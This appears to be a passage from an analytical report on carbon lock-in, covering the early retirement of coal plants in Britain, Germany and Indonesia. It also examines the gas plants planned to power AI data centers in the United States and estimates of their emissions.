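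Commitment accounting captures little of this. It counts emissions from the boiler in a badly insulated house only until the boiler wears out, although the house will then need another heater of about the same size. Tong and colleagues had no records of individual units in homes and offices, so they assumed that this equipment ages like the power plants in the same region. Varying its lifetime from 20 to 60 years moved their 658 Gt total only between 613 and 719 Gt. That test leaves out the walls and streets that determine how much energy people need.

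Demand for energy locks in carbon emissions only while the energy supply is dirty. If a badly insulated house gets an electric heat pump in place of its gas boiler, and the grid runs on wind and nuclear power, the house still wastes energy through its walls but causes few emissions. If it gets another gas boiler, the same walls lead to more emissions for as long as the house stands.

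## What it takes to retire fossil infrastructure early

Owners can close a power plant before the end of the forty-year life that most estimates of committed emissions assume, or keep it open and run it for fewer hours. Either choice costs money, and much depends on who pays. Britain, Germany and Indonesia have all tried to end coal power or close a coal plant early, and each planned to divide the cost differently.

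### When early closure pays

Seto and colleagues draw a power plant's value to its owner as a curve over time. The curve falls during the investment period, while the owner pays for construction. It rises during the payback period, as electricity sales repay that spending, and crosses zero when the profit period begins. Profits last until repairs to the aging plant begin to use up the earnings. The owner has to choose a replacement before then, because financing and permits take years.

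Suppose a plant costs $2 billion to build, earns $100 million a year after running costs, and could last 40 years. Ignoring interest, it pays for itself after 20 years. If the owner closes it at age 10, they lose 30 years of earnings, or $3 billion. The first $1 billion is stranded investment, because it would have paid off the rest of the construction cost, and the other $2 billion is stranded profit. If the owner closes the plant at age 30, they lose $1 billion, all of it profit. The stranded profit is only a forecast, since a cheaper competitor could have taken the plant's customers anyway.

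Closing a working plant saves money only when the full cost of a clean replacement is lower than the cost of keeping the old plant running. A pollution rule can raise the cost of staying open, as a carbon price does, but it is more likely to close older plants because they have fewer years over which to spread the cost of new equipment. Suppose a coal plant runs for $35 per MWh, a clean replacement costs $50, and a government requires filters that cost $500 million for a 1 GW plant generating 3.85 million MWh a year. If the plant has ten years left, the filters add $13 per MWh, for a total of $48, and the plant stays open. If it has five years left, they add $26, for a total of $61, and the owner saves money by closing it.

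In *Early retirement of power plants in climate mitigation scenarios*, Fofrich, Tong and colleagues (2020) point out that many fossil-fuel plants keep operating at a loss, and suggest that governments may need to ban some plants outright.

### Britain built no new plants

Britain's last coal plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, closed on 30 September 2024, ending 142 years of burning coal for electricity in the country. Carbon Brief's *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal* describes two rapid declines separated by a plateau of more than a decade.

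Coal's share of British electricity fell from 65 percent in 1990 to 32 percent by 2000. This first decline had little to do with climate policy. A European directive on acid rain had raised the cost of running coal plants, gas prices were falling, and a more efficient type of gas turbine had become available, so the newly privatized electricity companies quickly built gas plants that displaced coal.

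The second decline began around 2012, when coal still supplied about 39 percent of UK electricity. As in the example above, stricter European air-pollution limits had already given owners of old plants a choice between installing expensive equipment and running for a limited number of hours before closing by the end of 2015. Many chose to close. In 2013 the government added a charge to the European carbon price, which made gas cheaper than coal. Wind and solar power grew quickly, and electricity demand had been falling since 2005. Coal's share dropped to 22 percent in 2015 and 9 percent in 2016. The government did not announce until 2015 that coal power would end by 2025, and it later brought the date forward to October 2024.

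Owners also ran the surviving plants less. Ratcliffe could generate 2 GW but produced only 1.35 million MWh in the first half of 2024, according to Argus Media's *UK's last coal-fired power plant Ratcliffe shuts* (2024). That is about 15 percent of what it could have produced at full power.

Britain's coal plants had little of their normal lives left when they closed. Ratcliffe opened in the late 1960s and ran for more than 55 years. Britain added its last new coal capacity in 1986, so any unit still burning coal in 2024 was at least 38 years old, about the age at which coal plants have usually closed. The decision not to build replacements was probably the most important. In 2008 a local council approved a new coal plant at Kingsnorth in Kent, which would have been Britain's first in 24 years. Protesters had climbed the chimney of the existing plant a few months earlier. The energy company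 E.On postponed the project in 2009 and cancelled it in 2010. If E.On had built it, the plant would have been little more than ten years old in 2024, with most of its cost still to recover.

Britain relied on charges and pollution rules, so plant owners bore the cost, along with electricity customers where owners could raise their prices. Most mining jobs had disappeared much earlier. Coal mining employed more than 700,000 people in the 1950s and fewer than 50,000 by 1990, and many former mining towns are still poor. By the 2010s, few miners were left to oppose the closures.

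### Germany paid its plant owners

Germany built a wave of new coal plants around 2010, and its coal companies and unions kept their influence, so the government negotiated. It set up a commission that included members of the affected groups. The commission proposed ending coal power by 2038, banning new plants and supporting the people who would lose work. In *Breaking the habit of fossil-fueled development*, Piggot and Erickson (2020) credit this planning with getting the coal exit law passed.

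The largest payments went to the two main producers of electricity from lignite, a soft brown coal that is especially dirty to burn. In 2021 Germany asked the European Commission to approve €4.35 billion in compensation, with €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for its eastern counterpart LEAG. European Union law generally forbids governments to subsidize companies, so the Commission had to judge whether the sums were justified. Modern Power Systems' *EC approves compensation for early phase out of coal* describes how Germany revised its method of calculating RWE's lost profits during the inquiry. The Commission approved RWE's payment in December 2023.

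The European Commission has since approved up to €1.75 billion in German support for LEAG. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*, this covers the fixed costs of closing early, help for employees who need new work, and lost profits calculated by an agreed formula. Nobody can observe those lost profits, and if coal would have become unprofitable before 2038 anyway, part of the money compensates LEAG for profits it would never have made.

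RWE agreed in 2022 to stop burning lignite in North Rhine-Westphalia by March 2030, eight years before Germany's national deadline. LEAG, another German lignite operator, is closing its plants between 2028 and 2038. RWE's eight years are measured from the legal deadline, and the plants' technical lives could have ended before or after it.

Until 2023, owners of hard coal plants in Germany could bid in auctions for payments to close early. Since then the grid regulator has been able to order closures without compensation, starting with the oldest plants and giving two and a half years' notice. It has not needed to do so, and in September 2026 it announced that owners had already closed enough plants to bring capacity below the 2029 limit (Collins and Wettengel, 2026, *German regulator says no new coal operation bans needed*). The energy company EnBW attributes the closures to the carbon price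 and cheap renewable power. This supports the suspicion that Germany paid for some closures the market would have brought about, but the evidence is for hard coal, and lignite plants have their own mines and different costs.

Market changes can also delay plant closures. After the American and Israeli attack on Iran in 2026 disrupted energy supplies, Chancellor Friedrich Merz warned that Germany might have to slow its closures. Some politicians wanted to bring back closed plants that grid operators keep in reserve. The consultancy Montel Energy Brainpool estimated that doing so would lower wholesale electricity prices for 2027 by up to 5 percent and raise the power sector's emissions by up to 10 percent.

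RWE's early date is not entirely secure either. The government may keep 3.6 GW of the company's lignite capacity on standby until the end of 2033, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany may continue to run some coal plants* (2026). RWE's chief executive said in August 2026 that the 2030 date had not changed. The government has postponed its official review of the coal exit to 2027 because it first wants to know how much new gas capacity companies will build.

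### Indonesia reversed a planned closure

Cirebon-1, a 660-megawatt coal plant in West Java, opened in 2012 with a thirty-year contract to supply electricity. In 2023 the Indonesian government, the Asian Development Bank and other partners agreed to close it in 2035, seven years before the contract ends. The early closure was meant to show how rich countries could help poorer ones stop using coal. It was the flagship project of the Just Energy Transition Partnership, a $20 billion program that a group of wealthy countries agreed with Indonesia in 2022.

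The closure could have avoided more than seven years of emissions, because a plant like this would normally get a new contract for another 10 or 20 years, according to Euromoney's *ADB*. At the average emissions for coal plants that Davis and Socolow used, the plant would release about 19 million tonnes of CO2 in seven years, and about 75 million in 27 years if it got a 20-year contract.

In 2024 the Indonesian authorities missed a key deadline and raised concerns that closing the Cirebon coal plant early would increase the cost of electricity subsidies (Reuters, *Indonesia backpedals on retiring Cirebon coal power plant early*, 2025). The government keeps electricity prices low, so if replacement power costs more than the contracted coal power, the state probably has to cover the difference. In December 2025 the chief economic minister, Airlangga Hartarto, confirmed that the government had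 cancelled the closure. None of these reasons involved data centers, which have helped keep coal plants open elsewhere.

In *Airlangga confirms Cirebon-1 early retirement canceled, ADB funds to be shifted*, Purba (2025) reports the minister's explanation that Cirebon-1 still has a long life ahead and is more efficient than older plants. The government plans to offer an older plant instead. Retiring an older plant makes sense for a treasury because it strands less value, but it also avoids fewer years of emissions, which defeats much of the climate purpose.

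The money was also slow to arrive, with only about $3 billion of the $20 billion materializing, according to the financial news service IFR. *The broken promise of coal transition finance* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) argues that the model is in doubt if the partnership cannot retire a single plant in Indonesia, the world's fourth-largest coal consumer. Germany's payments suggest that paying for early closure can work, and one failure does not show otherwise. But Germany paid its own companies out of its own budget under a binding law, whereas the Indonesian plan needed foreign lenders, a state-owned utility and a private owner to agree on each step.

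### How early plants close in climate scenarios

Researchers use computer models of the economy, energy and climate to work out how the world could limit warming. In these models, emissions from power plants fall steeply, but the results don't always show how old the plants are when they close. Fofrich and colleagues calculated these ages for 171 scenarios from six leading models.

One study compared the coal and gas power that each scenario called for in each region with the plants that already existed there. It assumed that each plant would run at its region's usual rate until it reached a chosen age, and that new plants would be added only where power fell short. If the existing plants could still generate more than the scenario called for, it counted the extra emissions as overshoot. It repeated the calculation for plant lifetimes from 10 to 60 years.

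Historically, coal plants have run for 39 years on average and gas plants for 36. In scenarios that meet the international climate targets, coal plants close one to three decades sooner, at roughly 10 to 30 years old, and many Chinese plants close before they are 20. Indonesia abandoned a plan to close Cirebon-1 in 2035, when the plant would have been 23, a typical closing age in these scenarios.

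If coal and gas plants run for a normal life of 37 years, they would emit 220 Gt more CO2 than the total of about 183 Gt allowed for them in scenarios that limit warming to about 1.5°C. The excess is 188 Gt for 2°C and 112 Gt for 3°C. Emissions from these plants fall by 6 percent a year in the 1.5°C scenarios, but they would fall by less than 3 percent a year if plants last 30 years or more.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Many of Fofrich and colleagues' calculations hold each plant's hours and lifetime fixed, though they acknowledge that owners can vary both. They also put the historical output of coal plants at about 65 percent of capacity, well above Davis and Socolow's 44 percent for newer plants, and the higher figure would inflate the overshoot.

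The result is still hard to reconcile with what governments have done. Most of the overshoot comes from plants that already exist, so a ban on new ones would not remove it. New construction makes it worse, and Fofrich and colleagues note that keeping an old plant running a little longer can sometimes help if it avoids building a new one. Britain did roughly this with Ratcliffe, and the United States, whose coal plants are old, could do the same. Piedmont Exedra's *Most dirty power plants in U.S. will be ready to retire* describes a study which found that a 2035 deadline for clean electricity would strand very few American plants, provided that companies stopped building new ones at once.

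Delay has since made faster cuts necessary. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) estimates that total global emissions must fall by about 4 percent a year until 2030, 7 percent a year in the early 2030s and 9 percent a year from 2035 to 2050. Even then, warming would exceed 1.5°C for some decades before coming back down.

### Who defends existing plants

People other than a plant's owner also have reasons to keep it open. Piggot and Erickson describe government departments whose job is to expand coal, oil and gas production, and towns where industry money supports the schools, museums and sports teams. Regulators may then favor coal for political reasons even when closing a plant would be cheaper. Fofrich and colleagues add that governments have kept unprofitable plants open with subsidies and favorable rules to spare communities the effects of closure.

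The defenders of fossil infrastructure also respond when a competitor appears. In Germany and Britain, wind and solar farms, which cost almost nothing to run, sometimes pushed electricity prices below zero and cut into the earnings of other generators. World Resources Institute's *Breaking Carbon Lock-In through Innovation and Decline* describes how energy companies and grid operators pushed back by curbing incentives for renewables and setting up markets that pay generators for being available, which tends to favor established plants. Grids do need power on windless evenings, but these rules also protect the defenders' income. The essay concludes that governments have to manage the decline of the old technology as well as support the new one. They can set phase-out dates, price carbon, end fossil-fuel subsidies, and reduce the number of industry representatives on advisory boards.

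Piggot and Erickson list three ways that lock-in has broken: outside shocks, deliberate policy, and a change in what people find acceptable. The British case fits Unruh's 2002 argument for an outside push fairly well. Cheap gas and European pollution rules came from outside the coal industry, and privatization created companies with no particular commitment to coal.

Shocks are less dependable. After the 1970s oil embargo, France invested so heavily in nuclear power that its share of French electricity rose from 25 percent in 1980 to 75 percent in 2012. Britain faced the same embargo, but its nuclear share rose only from 12 to 19 percent. Seto and colleagues attribute the difference to each country's existing institutions. A shock can even strengthen the old system, as when the 2026 war revived the case for German coal.

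Changes in public opinion take effect slowly, but they can make it easier to pass a law. The United States banned the pesticide DDT only after more than a decade of campaigning about its risks, when its use was already falling. The protests against E.On's planned coal plant at Kingsnorth may have worked in a similar way. Carbon Brief partly credits protest and political action for the end of British coal construction, though falling electricity demand and the financial crisis could also have discouraged E.On from building the plant.

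### Closing a plant and leaving a fuel

An owner or a government can close a single plant on a chosen date, but ending coal power across a country takes longer. Britain stopped using coal power 44 years after its coal generation peaked in 1980, and about 12 years after the final decline began. German law allows coal power until 2038, although the government's latest plan leaves open an exit by 2035.

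Countries have also often replaced coal with another fossil fuel. Britain's first decline in coal use was mostly a switch to gas, which still supplied about a third of its electricity in 2023. Ontario, Canada, has built more than 9 GW of gas plants since 2006. According to the World Resources Institute essay, many of them are expected to last 30 years and to have owners and suppliers who want to keep them open. In the terms used for AI models, a move from coal to gas is an exit from coal but only turnover within fossil fuels.

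Electricity is also the easier part of the energy system to change. Renewables supplied about 55 percent of the electricity Germany used in 2025, yet fossil fuels still made up about 65 percent of its energy consumption in 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Germany aims to phase out fossil fuels by 2045* (2026). Most of that was oil and gas, which people burn in cars, boilers and factories. Germany could end its coal power by dealing with a few dozen companies, but to replace its cars and boilers it has to persuade millions of households, most of which will consider switching only when their current car or boiler breaks.

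## Data centers, chips and the power plants built for them

A data center's owner may replace its chips after five years, while the power plant that supplies them could run for forty. American companies are planning many gas plants to supply data centers, and some utilities are keeping old coal plants open, partly to meet the same demand. AI adds directly to carbon lock-in through these plants. How much it adds depends on how many plants companies build, how many hours the plants run, and whether they close once a cleaner supply is available.

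### How long each part lasts

Companies depreciate equipment, meaning they spread its cost over the years they expect to use it. In 2025 Alphabet, the parent of Google, spread the cost of its servers over six years and Meta over five and a half. Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster. The choice affects reported profits because a company that buys $30 billion of servers records a cost of $5 billion a year if it assumes they last six years and $10 billion a year if three.

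In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that these periods were too long. He put the product cycle of Nvidia's AI chips at two to three years and estimated that the largest buyers would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that month that chips the company had shipped six years earlier were still running at full capacity. Both could be right, because an old chip can keep working and still lose most of its value when a new one does more with the same electricity. An operator with a fixed power supply then has good reason to replace the old chip. The dispute matters little to the question of lock-in, since three years and six years are both short compared with the life of a power plant.

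| Part of the site | Usual life in years | Chip generations it outlasts, at five years each |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 3 to 6 | – |
| Power contract | 10 to 20 | 2 to 4 |
| Cooling and electrical equipment | 10 to 20 | 2 to 4 |
| Building | 20 to 40 | 4 to 8 |
| Gas plant | 36 to 40 | 7 to 8 |
| Grid lines and substation | 40 or more | 8 or more |

The chip lifetimes come from company accounts and the dispute about them, and the gas plant lifetimes are based on past closures and the usual forty-year assumption. The other lifetimes are rules of thumb. Power contracts vary most in length. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for 20 years, longer than any chip now in its data centers is likely to run.

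Because chips have short lives, the owner of a data center gets regular chances to shut down, which the owner of a coal plant does not. If a site opens in 2027 with its own 1 GW gas plant, its owner will have bought chips about eight times by the plant's fortieth year. Each set costs tens of billions of dollars, whereas the plant costs about $2 billion to build. An owner who loses confidence in AI can decline to buy the next set and abandon the plant, a comparatively small investment.

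But an owner who does buy new chips will want to use the full power supply again, so replacing chips doesn't help retire the gas plant. A grid connection can also attract a new plant after the old one has closed. At Homer City in Pennsylvania, a developer is building a 4.5 GW gas plant on the site of a retired coal plant to power a data center campus, according to Cleanview's *How Many Gas Power Plants Is America Going To Build?* The existing transmission lines were probably a large part of the site's appeal.

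### Why developers choose gas

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta could together spend $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*. That is more than the estimated $647 billion cost of building every gas plant under development in the United States.

This difference in scale explains much of why developers choose gas. According to Rhodium Group's *Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (2026), developers put speed first because each month of delay postpones the return on the chips, by far the more valuable asset. If $30 billion of chips last five years, each idle month wastes about $500 million, so a four-month delay costs as much as the gas plant. If that plant emits 2.5 million tonnes a year, a carbon price of $30 a tonne would add about $75 million to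 its annual running costs, less than the chips lose in value over five idle days. Erickson and colleagues found that an average carbon price of about $20 a tonne would make replacing gas plants worthwhile, but their calculation assumes that a replacement is ready when the owner wants it.

Many developers intend their gas plants as a stopgap until they can connect to the grid. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), which Bloomberg Philanthropies commissioned, warns that owners may keep running them afterward because it saves them money. If on-site gas power costs $35 per MWh to generate and grid power costs $60, for example, the owner saves $25 on every MWh by running the plant. If the plant emits 0.48 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, grid power becomes cheaper only at a carbon price above $52 a tonne.

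### How much gas companies plan to build

Published totals range from about 60 GW to almost 380 GW, mostly because they include different projects. Martos (2026), who manages Global Energy Monitor's tracker of oil and gas plants, counted 378 GW of American gas capacity in development in August 2026, up from 252 GW in January. Her total includes projects that companies have only announced. Half of it, 189 GW, would serve data centers directly, meaning that a data center is the plant's main customer. The 189 GW therefore excludes most plants that supply data centers through the public grid.

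S&P Global (2026) counted only 156.9 GW of planned fossil capacity in the second quarter, nearly all of it gas. The total grew 1 percent from the first quarter, after two years of double-digit quarterly growth. The count covers planned projects and those in early construction, so it probably leaves out many of the announcements that Martos includes. Environment America, an advocacy group, counted 60.4 GW of gas capacity that companies planned to add to the grid by 2030, compared with 20.4 GW in early 2023.

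Capacity under construction is a better guide than announced capacity. Martos found 52 GW of gas capacity under construction in the United States, twice as much as in China. Of that, 16.9 GW was for data centers, or 9 percent of the 189 GW. The commitment accounting ratio of about 1 Gt of lifetime CO2 per 12 GW of new gas gives a rough estimate of the emissions each total implies.

| What the count covers | Capacity (GW) | CO2 over forty years (Gt) |
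|---|---|---|
| Under construction for data centers (Martos) | 16.9 | 1.4 |
| All gas under construction (Martos) | 52 | 4.3 |
| Planned for the grid by 2030 (Environment America) | 60.4 | 5.0 |
| Planned fossil plants (S&P Global) | 156.9 | 13 |
| In development for data centers (Martos) | 189 | 16 |
| All gas in development (Martos) | 378 | 32 |

### What 60.4 gigawatts would commit

If every 12 GW of capacity emits 1 Gt of CO2 over forty years, 60.4 GW would emit about 5 Gt, or roughly 3 percent of the 150 Gt that remained in the carbon budget for 1.5°C in 2026. That averages 0.13 Gt a year, about 0.3 percent of current global emissions.

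The ratio is based on the average gas plant of the past, so it may not fit the plants companies are planning. Cleanview found that 63 percent of planned gas projects are combined-cycle plants, which use their waste heat to generate more electricity and should run about two thirds of the time. Another 34 percent are peakers, which run only when demand is highest. A combined-cycle plant emits about 0.37 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, so 1 GW running two thirds of the time would emit about 86 million tonnes over forty years, close to the 83 million that Davis and Socolow calculated. A 1 GW peaker that runs 10 percent of the time and emits 0.55 tonnes per MWh would emit only 19 million. With this mix, 60.4 GW would emit about 3.7 Gt, so the 5 Gt figure is somewhat high unless the peakers run more than expected.

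Data centers would also use only part of this power. Utilities don't assign plants to particular customers, so any figure for their share is an assumption. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, assumes that 40 percent of the power from planned utility gas plants will go to data centers, which would put their share of the emissions at about 2 Gt. The rest would supply homes, factories and electric cars, or replace power from older plants. Where new gas replaces coal, total emissions could fall for a time, as they did in Britain.

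### Four estimates of emissions

Most of the alarming estimates concern plants that developers want to build on or beside data center sites. Estimates for plants of the same capacity differ by a factor of two, largely because they are based on different assumptions about running hours.

| Source | Capacity (GW) | CO2 a year (million) | Per GW (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Integrity Project | 143 | 662 tons | 4.6 |
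| Sierra Club, twelve largest sites | 45 | 180 short tons | 4.0 |
| Bloomberg | 126 | 318 tonnes | 2.5 |
| BloombergNEF | 165 | 345 tonnes | 2.1 |

*The Power Behind AI* (2026), by the American watchdog group Environmental Integrity Project, identifies 74 planned gas plants. The group estimates that they would emit 662 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Argus Media's *Texas leads US push to power data centers with gas* (2026). That is about 0.53 tons per MWh if the plants ran at full capacity all year, the rate of a fairly inefficient gas turbine, so the estimate is best read as an upper limit.

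Bloomberg's reporters estimated that 99 planned gas plants for data centers would emit about 318 million tonnes a year, compared with 1,485 million from all American power plants in 2025 (Day and Chediak, 2026, *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*). They used 126 GW of planned on-site capacity and a typical burn rate for single-cycle turbines, which don't reuse their waste heat, and assumed the plants would run between 60 and 100 percent of the time (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Data Center Gas Plants to Boost US Power Emissions by 20%*). The 318 million figure matches the lower end of that range. If the plants ran constantly, they would emit about 530 million tonnes a year.

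BloombergNEF estimates that the on-site gas plants announced for American data centers would emit 345 million tonnes a year if companies built all of them. These plants account for 165 GW of the 181 GW proposed worldwide, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). BloombergNEF also says the increase equals 10 percent of American power emissions in 2025, although 345 million tonnes would be about 23 percent. The 10 percent figure may count only the emissions beyond what the grid would have produced in supplying the same electricity.

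The plants' total emissions depend even more on how long they stay open than on how hard they run. At 345 million tonnes a year, they would emit 1.7 billion tonnes if they are a five-year stopgap and nearly 14 billion if they run for forty years. Engines and small turbines may not last that long, but there is no record of how long plants like these operate beside data centers.

In November 2026 Sierra Club's *Artificial Intelligence, Real Pollution* projected that the American power sector will emit 2.3 billion short tons (2.1 billion metric tons) of CO2 in 2030, as much as in 2011. Tom's Hardware's *US data centers could wipe out 15 years' worth of progress* puts that total at 42 percent more than in 2025. Data centers that utilities serve account for 170 million short tons of the increase, the twelve largest on-site projects for 180 million, and the other on-site plants for 331 million.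 On-site plants therefore account for three quarters of the projected increase, though the figure for the twelve largest is the maximum their air permits would allow.

Very few of these plants exist. In March 2026, data centers worldwide had 2 GW of on-site gas plants in operation and another 7.5 GW under construction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). The Sierra Club's projection for 2030 fairly describes what would happen if developers carried out their plans on time, but it is much too confident as a forecast.

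Researchers at Harvard estimated the emissions that data centers already cause. They used satellite images to identify 403 hyperscale data centers, the largest class, and estimated each one's electricity use from May 2024 to April 2025 under several assumptions about how hard it was running. They then calculated emissions from the mix of power plants on each regional grid. Brownstein's *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers* reports that the centers used between 68 and 99 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million MWh) and caused about 25.7 million tonnes of CO2. Fossil fuels supplied about 54 percent of the electricity. Outside experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Magnitude of U.S. data center pollution estimated as climate talks address AI* (2026) found the modeling reasonable, given how little companies disclose.

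The Harvard method gives each data center an average share of its region's emissions. It does not show which plants companies built or kept open because of data centers, which is what matters for lock-in. Still, its total helps put planned plants in scale. eNCA's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* reports that a 7.5 GW gas plant planned for Amazon's data centers in Texas already has its air permits, and that workers have begun clearing the site. At Bloomberg's rate of 2.5 million tonnes per GW, the plant would emit about 19 million tonnes a year, nearly three quarters as much as all 403 data centers in the Harvard study.

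### Old plants that run longer and harder

Data centers can add to committed emissions even if no one builds a new power plant. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) compared scenarios with higher and lower data center demand. In every scenario, companies can add little new capacity before 2030, so existing gas and coal plants run more and meet 55 to 85 percent of the additional demand. By 2035, companies have had time to build clean power, so the outcome depends much more on market conditions for it.

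Utilities can also postpone retiring power plants. In the Sierra Club press release *NEW* (2026), campaign manager Amy Kelly accuses the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, of delaying coal retirements indefinitely to serve data centers. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, makes the same claim about several states in *The Problem of Data Centers*. In 2025, BloombergNEF predicted that data centers could extend the life of coal and gas plants, according to Energy Connects' *AI to Prop Up Fossil Fuels and Slow Emissions Decline, BNEF Says*.

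It is hard to tell how many of these delays data centers caused. Utilities also face rising demand from other customers, expensive replacements and a federal government that favors coal. In April 2025 President Trump signed an order to expand coal mining, citing data center demand as a justification. A utility that wants to keep a profitable plant open has reason to cite the same demand, whether or not it decided the matter.

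Keeping a 1 GW coal plant open for five more years adds about 21 million tonnes of CO2 if it runs average hours. A new gas plant of the same size commits as much CO2 as the coal plant would emit in about twenty more years. A short delay in closing the coal plant can therefore commit less CO2 than building a gas plant instead, provided the coal plant does then close. But the delay also exposes people nearby to more harmful air pollution.

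### Why much of this may never happen

The main obstacle to building gas plants for data centers is getting turbines. Turbine prices have risen by 50 percent, and one manufacturer is offering production slots for 2032, according to Tom's Hardware. In Martos's count, more than half of the gas projects for data centers had no named turbine or engine maker, and nearly a quarter had no start year. Developers also pushed back the start dates of about 45 GW of projects worldwide in the first half of 2026. Workers who maintain turbines are in short supply too, according to Canary Media's *Data center demand is soaring, and off-grid gas won't fix the problem*.

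The turbine shortage reduces the number of plants that get built, but it also raises their emissions per MWh. Developers who can't get a large turbine buy engines and small turbines, which companies normally use to meet peak demand. Engine capacity in development for data centers more than tripled in six months, to 45 GW.

*America's big but uncertain gas boom* (McCarthy) cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's finding that 75 percent of the capacity that applies for a grid connection has historically dropped out. If the same share of the data center gas plants not yet under construction failed, about 43 GW would go ahead. Adding the 16.9 GW already under construction would bring the total to about 60 GW and the commitment to about 5 Gt. This is a rough guide, since the historical rate covers every kind of power project and some on-site plants never apply for a grid connection.

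Data center growth has had a small effect on global emissions so far. Data centers used 448 TWh in 2025 and caused 189 million tonnes of CO2, according to PBS's *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centers*. The International Energy Agency put their 2024 use at about 415 TWh. The extra 33 TWh would have added about 14 million tonnes of CO2 at data centers' average emissions rate, or 36 million if coal had supplied all of it. Either amount is less than a tenth of one percent of global emissions, though the 33 TWh is imprecise because the two totals come from separate reports. As with any new plant, first-year emissions are a poor guide to how much will be emitted over the following decades.

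Owners could run gas plants for fewer hours as wind and solar power expand. This is easier for a plant on the grid than for one that is a data center's only source of power, because the data center needs electricity day and night.

### When clean power adds to demand

Technology companies have signed many contracts for clean electricity, and the International Energy Agency expects renewables to meet about half of the growth in data center demand. At the UN climate talks in November 2026, Turkey and the International Telecommunication Union launched a voluntary pledge to run data centers on clean power. Ireland requires developers to match 80 percent of a new data center's annual demand with additional renewable energy, but not until six years after the center opens.

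Capacity figures can make the electricity supply look cleaner than it is. In its 2025 outlook, BloombergNEF expected renewables and storage to provide more than half of the new capacity that data centers need by 2035, but fossil fuels to generate almost two thirds of the additional electricity. A solar farm produces nothing at night, so a GW of solar capacity generates much less over a year than a GW of gas capacity can.

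In theory, too, more clean power may not displace fossil power. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models a policymaker who decides how much renewable capacity to provide and an AI developer who then chooses how capable a model to build. Capability x runs from 0 to 1 and requires energy k × x^(1+α), where α sets how fast energy needs rise with capability. The developer uses renewable power first and can buy more electricity from the grid, some of it fossil. The result depends on whether the market value of capability grows faster than the energy it requires.

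An example with invented prices shows both cases. Suppose the most capable model needs 100 units of energy, and energy use rises with the square of capability, so a model half as capable needs 25. Fossil power costs $6 a unit and renewable power costs $2. A model's value rises with the cube of its capability, reaching $500 for the most capable model. With fossil power alone, that model would cost $600 to run and every smaller model would also lose money, so the developer builds nothing. If the policymaker then makes 40 units of renewable power available, the most capable model costs $80 for those units and $360 for the other 60, or $440 in total. Its profit of $60 is more than the $46 the developer could make by stopping at 40 units, so the developer builds it. The renewable investment has raised fossil use from zero to 60 units.

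If value rises only in proportion to capability, the same investment has the opposite effect and cuts fossil use to zero. With fossil power alone, the developer stops at a capability of about 0.42 and uses 17 units of fossil energy. Once 40 units of renewable power are available, it uses all 40 to reach a capability of 0.63 and buys no fossil power, because the next unit would cost more than it would earn.

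Gui and Dai call the worse outcome an "adaptation trap". AI helps people cope with climate damage, for example through better weather forecasts, so it becomes more valuable as the damage grows. That strengthens the case for the most capable models even when fossil fuels supply some of their power. They think that, near today's frontier, the value of AI models may be growing at least as fast as their energy needs, which would make the trap more likely. Cheaper renewables can make it worse unless they become cheap enough to replace fossil power completely.

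The model covers a single period, so power plants in it don't age and no owner has to decide whether to close one early. It can explain why a developer might keep buying fossil power, but not how long the plants supplying it would stay open. The calibrated case study shows that either outcome is possible with realistic numbers, but not which one is happening. In practice, a company's clean power contracts prove little about displacement unless its total electricity demand is also known.

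### Who pays if demand falls

The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that public support for AI infrastructure creates path dependence. Large technology companies chose to improve AI mainly by using more computing power. Seven of them made up more than 30 percent of the S&P 500's value, so the government has reason to fear their failure and to help them with land, approvals and purchases. AI Now expects this support to lock in infrastructure that the public will pay for over many years, through taxes and energy bills, and to help the same companies stay dominant.

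The prediction about costs is plausible, since power plants and grid lines last much longer than the chips they serve. The prediction about dominance is weaker, because a data center can run any company's model and a gas plant on the grid can supply any customer. AI Now's evidence consists mostly of announcements, policies and stock prices, which show what the companies want but not that public support would keep them dominant.

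A collapse in demand could end the lock-in and leave the infrastructure stranded. Demand could fall if investors lose patience or if developers learn to do more with fewer chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled leading American ones but needed far less computing power, and Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded that more efficient AI would lead to "exponentially more demand". Spending so far has been consistent with his prediction.

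A power plant can keep running after the investment in it is stranded. American companies built roughly 200 GW of gas capacity in the early 2000s, more than the market needed, and several of the largest owners went bankrupt. Their plants stayed open under new owners and ran far more hours once shale gas made fuel cheap. A gas plant that loses its data center could likewise sell power to other customers if it is connected to the grid. A plant without a connection is more likely to close, unless its owner can move the engines elsewhere.

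If a developer builds its own plant, it and its lenders bear the loss, but if a utility builds the plant, the utility's other customers may have to pay through their bills. An opinion article in Common Dreams makes this complaint about Southern Company, a utility group in the American South with more than 20 GW of planned gas capacity. As You Sow's *New Report Finds Data Center Demand Overstated* (2025) announced a joint study with the Sierra Club which found that exaggerated forecasts were driving the rush to build gas plants. If that is right, the Sierra Club's 2030 projection is also in doubt, because it assumes that developers complete their on-site plants.

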